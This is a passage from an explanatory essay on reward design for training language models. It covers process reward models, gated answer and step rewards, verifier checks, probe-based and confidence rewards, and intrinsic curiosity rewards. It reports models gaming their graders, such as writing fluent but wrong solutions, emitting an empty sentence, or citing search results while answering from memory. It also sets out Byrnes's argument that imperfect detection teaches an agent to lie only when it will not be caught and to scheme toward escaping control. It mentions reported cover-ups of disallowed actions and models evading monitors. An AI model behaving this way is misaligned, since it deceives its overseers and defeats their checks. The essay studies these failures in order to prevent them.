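With Skywork as the judge, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3 or 4%. The model wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out what the judge liked about them, the researchers had the trained model solve new problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

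- 0.246 for the model before training,
- 0.641 after training, and
- 0.472 after training, with the solutions reworded.

So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, disappeared when the wording changed. That share may be somewhat too high, because there is no figure for how much rewording would have lowered the untrained model's scores. The other 57% remained after rewording, so it presumably came from the mathematical content, but that content still led to wrong answers.

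With Qwen as the judge, the reward reached 1.0 within a hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the empty sentence from the table, which announces that it will solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no errors, so its lowest step score is high. Lightman and colleagues had also counted neutral steps as good when they scored solutions, but this did no harm because every solution they compared was a serious attempt.

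Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen, whose average score fell by 0.85 when the researchers changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution. A model that detected only fluency wouldn't have lowered its score, because the solution was the same. Qwen seems to fail on the empty sentence because it checks only for mistakes, and the sentence doesn't contain any.

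AIME problems are also far too hard for a model of this size, so accuracy was likely to stay low under any reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *VeriGate*. They trained on the easier MATH problems and multiplied Qwen's step scores together. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six tests was 10.0% when only step scores were rewarded and 24.8% when only answers were. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.9% and 42.0%. The larger model may be harder to mislead, but its training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which limits how much training can change any model.

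Fixing one flaw in a grader tends to expose another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers and rewarded for matching points that people had made. At first the reward counted how many of those points the critique covered, so the model made far too many points. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points. Later in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to look for repetition.

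### Adding, multiplying and gating

An exact check on the answer would have exposed both trained models that Tiwari and colleagues describe, which suggests rewarding the answer and the steps together. Let *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *s* be the combined step score, between 0 and 1. A designer can add the two, multiply them, or add the step score to the answer reward only when the answer is right, which gives *r*(1 + *s*).

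| Solution | Added: *r* + *s* | Multiplied: *r* × *s* | Steps paid only if right: *r*(1 + *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, steps scored 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Right answer, steps scored 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Wrong answer, steps scored 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, steps scored 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding step rewards to the answer reward still lets a model gain from impressive steps that lead to a wrong answer, and how much it gains depends on the weight given to the steps. If the designer multiplies *s* by more than 1.25, the third solution in the table, which has good steps but a wrong answer, earns more than the second, which has poor steps but the right answer. The step rewards that Yu and colleagues added did not reduce accuracy at a weight of 1, but *Stop Summation* reports that a run with both kinds of reward collapsed at training step 365 after the researchers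 doubled the step rewards.

Multiplying the answer reward by the judge's score for the steps removes any reward for a wrong answer, but it also lets the judge cancel the reward for a right one. If the model finds a correct proof of an unfamiliar kind and the judge scores it 0.1, the model gets almost no reward. Adding the step score as a bonus only when the answer is right avoids this, because every right answer still gets more reward than any wrong one, and the judge's score affects only how right answers rank against each other.

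*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a similar repair for an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's reward had five components, which covered its behaviour as well as its answers. Combining them linearly led to reward hacking and collapse. In one of the book's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma repaired the search agent's reward with a smooth gate on correctness, so that good behaviour earned little if the answer was poor. Without the behavioural components, the agent made needless tool calls, and training with a reward for answers alone collapsed where training with the combined reward did not.

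### When every attempt fails

When only right answers earn a reward, a problem that the model fails on every attempt gives RLVR nothing to compare, because every attempt scores zero. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that their smaller model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems, and still got none on 39.9% after one pass through the training data.

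Their method, VeriGate, therefore reverses the gate. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it uses only the answers. If every attempt fails, it uses the step scores. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a promising start gets more credit if the steps after it also score well. For steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Training then compares each credit with the average for that problem.

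Average accuracy on the six tests was 27.8% for the smaller model and 43.6% for the larger one, compared with 24.8% and 42.0% when only answers were rewarded. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which small tests can inflate. For example, the larger model's 50% improvement on AIME is one more question out of 30.

The gate seems to account for most of the improvement. Without it, VeriGate's accuracy on the smaller model dropped to 21.7%. Adding the gate to the crude product reward raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the answer reward to every step score without a gate, and found that giving the answer more weight didn't consistently help.

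Scores from a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, give some idea of how much gaming remained. On hard problems, the model trained on the product of Qwen's step scores averaged 0.51 from Qwen but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 from Qwen and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both trained models got under 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate improved the working by Math-Shepherd's measure, but that working still rarely led to a correct answer.

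Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick has no effect on VeriGate if it shifts or rescales all the credits for a problem equally. This guarantee doesn't cover a turn of phrase that adds 0.1 to every *step's* score. In a five-step solution, that phrase would add 0.5 to the first step's credit and 0.1 to the last step's, so training could still favour it.

### Taking the evidence away

Reasoning steps that don't affect the answer are a particular problem in search agents, which can run a search, cite the results and still answer from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this *tool-call hacking* in *Proof-of-Use* and try to prevent it by changing the evidence and checking whether the agent responds to the change.

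After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it plans to use. It earns a reward for valid citations. The training system then replaces the cited documents with irrelevant text and measures the agent's confidence that the results are helpful. If that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the step earns a reward of 0.7. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the system instead inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in confidence.

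Another part of the reward is for the answer. Early in training, it depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, then shifts towards whether the answer is correct as the agent's accuracy improves. The overall reward averages the three parts, so the other rewards are added to the one for a correct answer.

This reward samples what the agent would have done with different evidence, so it comes closer to testing a disposition. But it tests the agent's judgment of whether the results were helpful, not its answer. An agent could become very good at recognizing relevant documents and still answer from memory. The inserted passages also needn't be true, so the agent can earn reward for judging plausible falsehoods helpful.

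Ma and colleagues compared their agent with DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools but was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a language model judged 67.2% of their agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for DeepResearcher+. On another such set, the scores were 78.0% and 67.4%. Their agent also scored higher on five sets it hadn't trained on. They had first trained it to imitate transcripts from GPT-5, but with that training alone it scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA.

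The agents also behaved differently. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool for reading the pages it found. In one test, the researchers replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". An agent trained on answers and formatting wrote that it had found the information and continued. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the results as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool.

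Training became unstable and often collapsed without the reward for evidence that supports the answer. That exercise reward seems to have helped the agent reach the point where an outcome reward was useful, much as a few hundred good examples did for the models that Yu and colleagues trained.

### Proofs that a program can check

In formal logic and mathematics, a designer can replace the learned judge with an exact one. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the stated assumptions. Fluent text and empty sentences therefore don't help a proof pass.

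*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to reward parts of a model's reasoning separately. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. The model has to argue all three cases, with a Lean proof for "true" and another for "false". The whole response earns reward for the right answer and correct formatting. Each argument also earns its own reward for reaching the right verdict, agreeing with the final answer and, if it includes a proof, passing Lean's check.

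The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, problems in English | 80.7% |
| With the problems also translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| … and trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| … and trained with a reward for the whole response | 92.7% |
| … and with separate rewards for each argument | 93.7% |
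| … and allowed to repair failed proofs when answering | 96.5% |

Most of the improvement came before any training, from stating the problems precisely. The separate rewards added one percentage point. Random rewards did nearly as well as rewards for the whole response, so small gains may not be due to the design of the reward. The experiment does show that step rewards have to be applied to the right steps. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, and was 90.8% when they applied every argument's reward to the whole response.

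Lean can't check that a translated problem means the same as the English one. AI tools translated the problems, and Chen and colleagues kept those that passed Lean's checks, including a check for a proof when the answer was "true" or "false". This makes gross mistranslations less likely, but a model can still give a valid proof of a statement that differs slightly from the English problem.

Even with a perfect translation, a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it. Suppose a model finds the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by trying whole numbers. It can then prove by substitution that 2 and 3 are roots, and cite the theorem that a quadratic has at most two. Lean would rightly accept this proof, because it is complete. The same model would find no roots for x² − 5x + 5 = 0, because they aren't whole numbers. Lean would reject a false proof for that equation, but on the first equation the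 model would get the same reward as one that could solve both.

In this setting, rewarding the steps is close to rewarding an outcome, because the proof is what the designer asked for and the checker verifies it. A model can produce a valid proof by insight, or by submitting attempts and using the error messages to fix them. In VeriLogic, repeated repair raised the share of proofs that passed from 42.3% to 76.4%. A repaired proof is as valid as one that passed the first time, whether or not the model understood why its first attempt failed.

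The same goes for people who read or publish the proof. If Lean accepts the proof, they have an excellent reason to believe the theorem, even if they can't explain any step of the proof. STOC's videos are meant to test whether someone can explain the result, which no proof checker does.

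## Can a reward be read from inside the model?

Proof checkers, process reward models and answer checkers all evaluate text the model writes, and that text may not reflect how the model reached its result. The remaining place to look is the numerical activity inside the network, called its *activations*.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and left out thoughts. Game scores are behaviorist, and so are reward models that learn from human ratings, because their input is the model's text. By the same standard, so is any score for written reasoning. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Such rewards are rare in textbooks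 (a reward for curiosity is one example), but Byrnes believes that much of human social and moral behaviour depends on them.

### Lying and getting caught

A designer who wants an honest agent can penalize only the lies that somebody detects. Byrnes argues that this reward can't separate "don't lie" from "don't get caught lying", and that the agent will learn the second rule.

Suppose the agent gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 10 from a detected one. A lie would go undetected on 20% of occasions, and the agent can tell which ones. Never lying earns 0, always lying earns an average of −7.8, and lying only when it's safe earns an average of 0.2. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change the last figure, because that agent is never caught. Better detection lowers the figure, but it stays above 0 until detection is perfect.

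A false statement is a lie only if the speaker didn't believe it, so even a grader who detected and penalized every falsehood would be rewarding accuracy rather than honesty. A behaviorist reward doesn't depend on what the speaker thinks, which is the difference between lying and being mistaken.

Byrnes goes further and predicts that a capable agent trained this way will *scheme*, meaning it will act cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control. The prediction is mainly about future AI that learns the way the brain does. It applies to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text.

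One of the eight objections Byrnes considers is that an agent punished often enough for sneaky behaviour will come to dislike it, especially if the designer sets traps that look like safe opportunities. Byrnes replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he won't sit in his cell waiting for the police, because the punishments only taught him which escapes fail. But the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, so the comparison assumes the desire that training was supposed to prevent. Byrnes also needs to claim that the agent will already have got away with small violations and earned reward for them, which is plausible if detection is imperfect from the start.

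Other objections rely on better graders. A classifier could learn from many labelled examples, or, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested, the grader could grow more capable along with the agent. Byrnes answers that an agent able to fool people can also fool a classifier trained on their labels. He concedes that a stronger grader might keep the agent from drifting far, but argues that it would still make mistakes and the reward would still favour exploiting them.

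Existing agents can learn exceptions to a rule when those exceptions increase their reward. Byrnes points out that they learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. So training may not produce "follow the rules" just because it's simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice".

Byrnes also rejects MONA and the proposal to keep the agent too ignorant to plan anything sneaky, because either would make the agent too weak to be useful. Byrnes does not expect commercial pressure to solve the problem either, since companies fix only the lies they notice.

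The remaining objection is that developers routinely train language models on human ratings without producing schemers. Byrnes replies that this training is weak and adds little ability, while models trained with RLVR have often lied and cheated. Later events give this reply some support. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes work at the AI company Anthropic, lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the things Claude and other AI systems have done. A penalty for getting caught would encourage such cover-ups, although they could also have other causes.

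The arithmetic about safe lies holds for any grader that makes mistakes the agent can predict. It doesn't settle whether a trained agent comes to *want* to lie safely.

### The spider you can't see

*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes a way for a reward to respond to a thought. Evolution could build a detector for a big spider in your field of view, but had no direct way to detect your belief that one is nearby and out of sight. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, you could close your eyes and feel better. Byrnes theorizes that the brain has a learned predictor that feeds into the reward. The predictor learns from real sightings but also responds to thoughts that resemble them, so believing the spider is there is unpleasant too.

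On this theory, people also get a small reward from imagining their friends' approval. That could explain why someone behaves well when no friend will ever find out.

A designer could try to copy this by training a detector on the activations that accompany known lies, hoping that it also responds to lies nobody has caught. The method depends heavily on that generalization, because the training examples come only from cases people could label. If the detector misses some kinds of lie, the reward favours lying in those ways, just as a behaviorist reward favours lying when nobody is looking. Rewarding thoughts also gives the agent a new way to cheat, because it can earn the reward just by having those thoughts, as people do when they imagine applause.

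Byrnes doesn't claim that reading an agent's thoughts is enough. Byrnes thinks rewarding curiosity makes an agent harder to align, and admits that the argument about scheming lacks a detailed account of how non-behaviorist rewards would avoid the problem.

### Rewarding confidence

The internal signal that costs least to read is confidence, because a language model computes it anyway. Before it writes each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several rewards built from these probabilities. One of them, *self-certainty*, is

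*r* = (1/*T*) · Σ D(U ‖ πₜ), summed over *t* from 1 to *T*.

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the solution, πₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token *t*, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, it works out as

D(U ‖ πₜ) = (1/*V*) · Σ log(1/(*V* · πₜ(*v*))), summed over every token *v*.

This score is 0 when the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the model puts more of its probability on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0.43 if one token gets 70% and the others get 10% each, and 2.08 if one gets 97% and the others get 1% each.

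The formula gives the same reward whichever token gets the 97%. A model that has just written "the square root of 5 is" gets as much reward for being sure of 2.5 as for being sure of 2.236.

Researchers still had reasons to trust confidence. In older work, training image classifiers to be more confident on unlabelled images had worked. A good boundary between two categories usually runs through a region with few examples, so a good classifier should be confident about most images. A related reward uses a *majority vote*: the model answers a question several times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer. This assumes that independent attempts agree more often when they are right.

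A shortcut can make a model confident in its steps, just as we would expect understanding to. A model that tries whole numbers has every reason to be sure once it finds one that fits, so neither reward would push it towards algebra.

### Sharpening

He and colleagues prove what happens under the majority-vote reward. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current policy. If one round of training went all the way to the best policy for that reward, *p* would become

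*p* · e^(1/β) / (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and β is 1. Three such rounds would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the probability of the right answer would fall below 4%. Real updates move these probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. As long as the most common answer stays the same, *p* tends to 1.

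He et al. call this *sharpening*, meaning that training strengthens what the model already tends to say, and they extend the analysis to the other confidence rewards. They also used another confidence reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each of 25 problems separately. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was correct. On the other three, its answer changed, twice for the better and once for the worse.

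Sharpening can still raise accuracy. If a model is right on 40% of single attempts, but its most common answer is right on 55% of problems, sharpening will raise its single-attempt accuracy to 55%. Majority-vote training on a larger set of about 17,000 problems at first matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition tests, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

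The theorem explains only part of the fall. If the most common answers never changed, the model in the example would reach 55% and stay there. So training must also change which answers are most common, presumably because an update on one problem affects the model's answers to others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that in three models, the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from training.

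He and colleagues tuned four settings for each of five confidence rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. The most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions very short, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1.
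- Rewards based on average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

The timing of collapse depended heavily on the model. One Llama model collapsed by step 40 and one Qwen model by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training on worked solutions did not collapse during the run. He and colleagues attribute these differences to how well each model's confidence matched correctness at the start. Their evidence is partly indirect. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. Batch size and the number of attempts per problem also changed the timing, but left the models in roughly the same order.

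This makes the collapse a useful test for choosing a model for RLVR. A developer can train each candidate on its own majority votes and see how long it lasts before collapsing. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs, and it needs no answer key.

### Forty problems at a time

Confidence rewards also work with little training data. He et al. trained every run for 600 steps and varied the number of problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test, without their answers, improved the model's results on that test and on a harder one. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. By one measure, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

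In another experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Its answers to those problems became uniformly wrong, yet it improved on two competition tests. One explanation they mention for such early gains is that the model learns the expected output format. As with VeriLogic's random rewards, a higher score after training doesn't show that the reward measured anything useful.

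### Training a probe

Confidence is a crude reading of a network's activity. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts something more specific. To train one, researchers run a model on many examples, record its activations, label each example, and fit the classifier to predict the labels. They keep the classifier small so that it has to rely on information the network already represents.

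Information about whether a model will succeed can be concentrated in a small share of its neurons. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began writing a solution, whether it would solve the problem. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough. Switching off the top 1% in a single layer reduced accuracy on MATH problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Switching off random neurons left it at 74.6%. They describe this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

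The researchers used the probes to predict success and to guide a search for solutions, but didn't train a model to raise the probes' readings. A reward based on such a probe would favour shortcuts, just as an outcome reward does, because the probe predicts only whether the answer will be right.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did use probes as a reward. They wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, has four steps:

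1. The model, Gemma 3 12B, writes long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the claims and uses web search to label each as supported or not. Probes learn to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.
2. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the model in training has to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. Gemini labels a sample of these responses, and two further probes learn to predict whether a retraction or a correction is a good one.
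4. During reinforcement learning, the relevant probe scores each response. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which come from the original Gemma.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from its corrections and retractions, and 35 came from inserting these into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and insertions reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31% without any reinforcement learning.

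The trained model made about 63 claims per answer, the same as before training, so it didn't avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed either. Gemini labelled the training data and judged the final results, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, though the researchers checked many labels by hand.

The probes also cost less, at about $3,800 to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web each time. And they detected information that Gemma couldn't express in text. When used to pick the best of 256 responses to each hallucination, the probes were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own ratings.

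### Does the signal survive training?

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a common worry that a model rewarded according to a monitor's readings may learn to evade the monitor. It could change its activations to produce the right probe readings without changing its behaviour.

The main safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the model in training has written, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The model in training can't affect the reading by changing its own activations, because the probe doesn't read them.

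Using a frozen copy solves one problem but gives up the original aim. The copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the reward does too, which makes it behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. The probe and the copy can together assess written claims with little compute, drawing on the copy's knowledge, but they can't detect when the model in training writes something it doesn't believe. The labels also mark whether a claim is supported, not whether the model believes it, so the method rewards factual accuracy and doesn't directly reward honesty.

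After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and found that they worked just as well. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a probe after training. But training had put no direct pressure on those activations, so the result is weak evidence that a probe would still work if it had. The researchers acknowledge that more optimization might change the result.

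The confidence rewards do come from the model being trained. Its confidence tracked correctness at first, but by the end the model was confident and wrong. Confidence may be an especially fragile signal, though. Making a well-scored solution more likely is almost the same as making the model more confident in it, so confidence rises whatever else happens.

Ordinary reinforcement learning puts less direct pressure on a probe. It makes high-scoring attempts more likely, but it doesn't adjust the network to raise the probe's reading on the same text, as training through the probe would. This should slow the model in learning to disguise dishonesty, but doesn't rule this out. A model that reasons at length could learn to write text that makes its activations look honest before it acts dishonestly.

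Fresh labels from outside the model may help to keep an internal signal accurate. While training a language model, Wang and colleagues also trained two small classifiers on its activations, the spread of its answers and their length. One predicted whether the majority answer was right, and the other picked out the doubtful problems on which a true answer would correct the training most. They obtained true answers for 20% of problems, used them to train both the model and the classifiers, and gave less weight to majority answers that looked unreliable. This method consistently beat plain majority voting and closed much of the gap to training with true answers for every problem.

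A cleaner test would be to train one model with rewards from a probe on its own activations, which change during training, and another with rewards from a probe on the activations of a frozen copy, then check both against new labels. The labels would have to be for something like lying, which can't be identified from the text alone.

### Reading without rewarding

Developers can also read a model's activations without training on what they find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One language model describes the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate.

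The tool is trained on an outcome reward. The researchers want faithful explanations, but they reward only the reconstruction. Nothing in the training directly requires a description to be readable or true, though the descriptions did become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

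Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now treats this kind of work as more urgent because, as models write down less of their thinking, rewards and monitors that depend on the writing will miss more of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

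According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reward must be more reliable than a monitor, because training reinforces whatever behaviour the reward mistakenly scores highly. Using such a tool as a reward could also make it useless as a monitor, since a clean reading might then show only that the model had learned to produce one. Prasad and colleagues kept reward and monitoring partly separate, and never trained the model on the scores of the probes that flagged its false claims.

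## Why reward learning itself when only results matter?

A model's confidence is one kind of *intrinsic reward*, meaning a reward computed from the agent's own experience or internal state rather than from its success at the task. Most intrinsic rewards encourage what we would call curiosity in people. They reward the agent for seeing something new, being surprised, or getting better at predicting what comes next, and they aren't designed to detect right answers.

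A designer who cares only about results can still have reason to reward learning itself. An agent rewarded for curiosity will sometimes look around when it could be working, but it can do the job far better than the same agent rewarded only for doing the job. The reason has to do with the agent's limits.

### One worm or four hundred

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the measure of success from the reward. Success, which they call *fitness*, is a number *F*(*h*) that scores everything that happens in the agent's lifetime, *h*. The reward *r* is the signal the agent learns from at each step, and it can be something else entirely. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function that makes a given agent most successful, on average, across the environments it might face:

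*r*\* = argmaxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *h* is the history that results when the agent spends a lifetime learning from *r* in a randomly chosen environment. The agent tries only to raise *r*. The designer tests different reward functions and keeps the one that produces the highest average *F*.

Rewarding success itself is always one of the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse. The following year, Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* how much better the best reward can do.

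In their experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Success is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird builds a model of the grid from experience and plans with it, but it treats what it can see now as all there is to know, so it can't account for where it has already looked.

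The researchers searched through rewards of the form

*r*(*s*, *a*) = β₁ · *fed*(*s*) + β₂ · (1 − 1/*c*(*s*, *a*)),

where *fed* is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took action *a* in state *s*. The second term pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
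| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than a bird with no reward. After its first worm, its model predicts food where it has found food before, so it keeps going back to the one place where the next worm can't be. The best reward fixes this by keeping the bird moving. The bird still needs the small reward for eating, or it would walk over worms without eating them.

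This advantage comes from the bird's limits and disappears without them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, so its reward made no difference. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, and rewarding it for eating already produced the best possible behaviour. For birds with planning limits between these two, adding a reward for novelty helped a lot, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

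They also returned to the bird that couldn't see the worm and ran it for longer. With the best reward, which was for novelty, it ate 0.075 worms per step. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.115. So the novelty reward made up for much, but not all, of the bird's poor memory.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. That seems right, because such an agent would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. The bird can't work out how much exploring is worthwhile, so the designer (or whoever searched for the reward) works it out in advance and builds the answer into the reward.

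The extra reward also has to be the right size. In an earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues, only food counted towards success, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but it then spent so long drinking that it ate too little.

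To avoid distorting the agent's behaviour in this way, a designer might prefer *shaping rewards*, which can speed up learning and are built to leave the best policy unchanged. But Singh and colleagues point out that these rewards lose their influence as the agent learns. The bird has to keep exploring for its whole life, so it needs a reward that permanently changes what it does.

### What evolution rewards

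Evolution is a similar case. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals don't try to maximize their descendants. They want food, sex, warmth and, in many species, something to investigate.

Evidence for the last of these includes experiments, recounted by Singh and colleagues, in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and in work Harry Harlow published in 1950, they spent hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward.

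Psychologists once tried to explain the pleasure of exploring as a learned association with the food it had led to. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the association. The pleasure also persists when exploring stops leading to food, whereas a learned pleasure would fade. Most psychologists therefore concluded that it was innate, a product of evolution.

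The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explain why evolution might make agents value more than descendants. An agent that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting descendants, but one that doesn't will do better if it also values intermediate steps, such as eating and having sex. Singh and colleagues conclude that hunger and curiosity differ in degree. Both reward behavior that tends to lead to descendants, but the behavior that curiosity rewards takes longer to do so.

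In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a grid with two boxes, which were always empty for the first half of its life. After that, every closed box contained food. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less while a box was opening (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps running between the boxes and opening them for no practical benefit, which looked like play. When the food arrived, they already knew what to do, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

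The parallel with evolution has limits. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution is not simply an optimizer, because organisms only need to be good enough to survive and reproduce. Many different ways of life meet that standard, with no overall ranking among them. So the formula for *r*\* defines what a designer should look for, but there is little reason to think human curiosity is the best kind available.

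A built-in reward can also go out of date. Evolution slowly brings each species' rewards into line with its fitness, but as Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, the other animals in an environment evolve too, which keeps changing what it takes to survive there.

### Ways to pay for learning

Searching through thousands of reward functions takes a lot of computation, so designers usually write an intrinsic reward by hand. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares what many of the standard intrinsic rewards encourage and how they fail. Four of them reward something close to learning.

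- *Prediction error* is ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖, the distance between what happened and what the agent's model *f* predicted.
- *Information gain* is D(*p*(*z* | *o*, *h*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)). It measures how far an observation *o* moves the agent's beliefs about some hidden fact *z*, given its history *h*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again.
- *Learning progress* is ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*ₒₗₐ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖ − ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*ₙₑw(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖, the amount by which the agent's prediction improves when it updates its model. This is an approximation. Belikov's exact definition is the information gained about the model's own parameters.
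- *Compression progress* is *C*(*p*ₒₗₐ, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₙₑw, *h*), where *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that a compression program *p* needs to store the agent's whole history.

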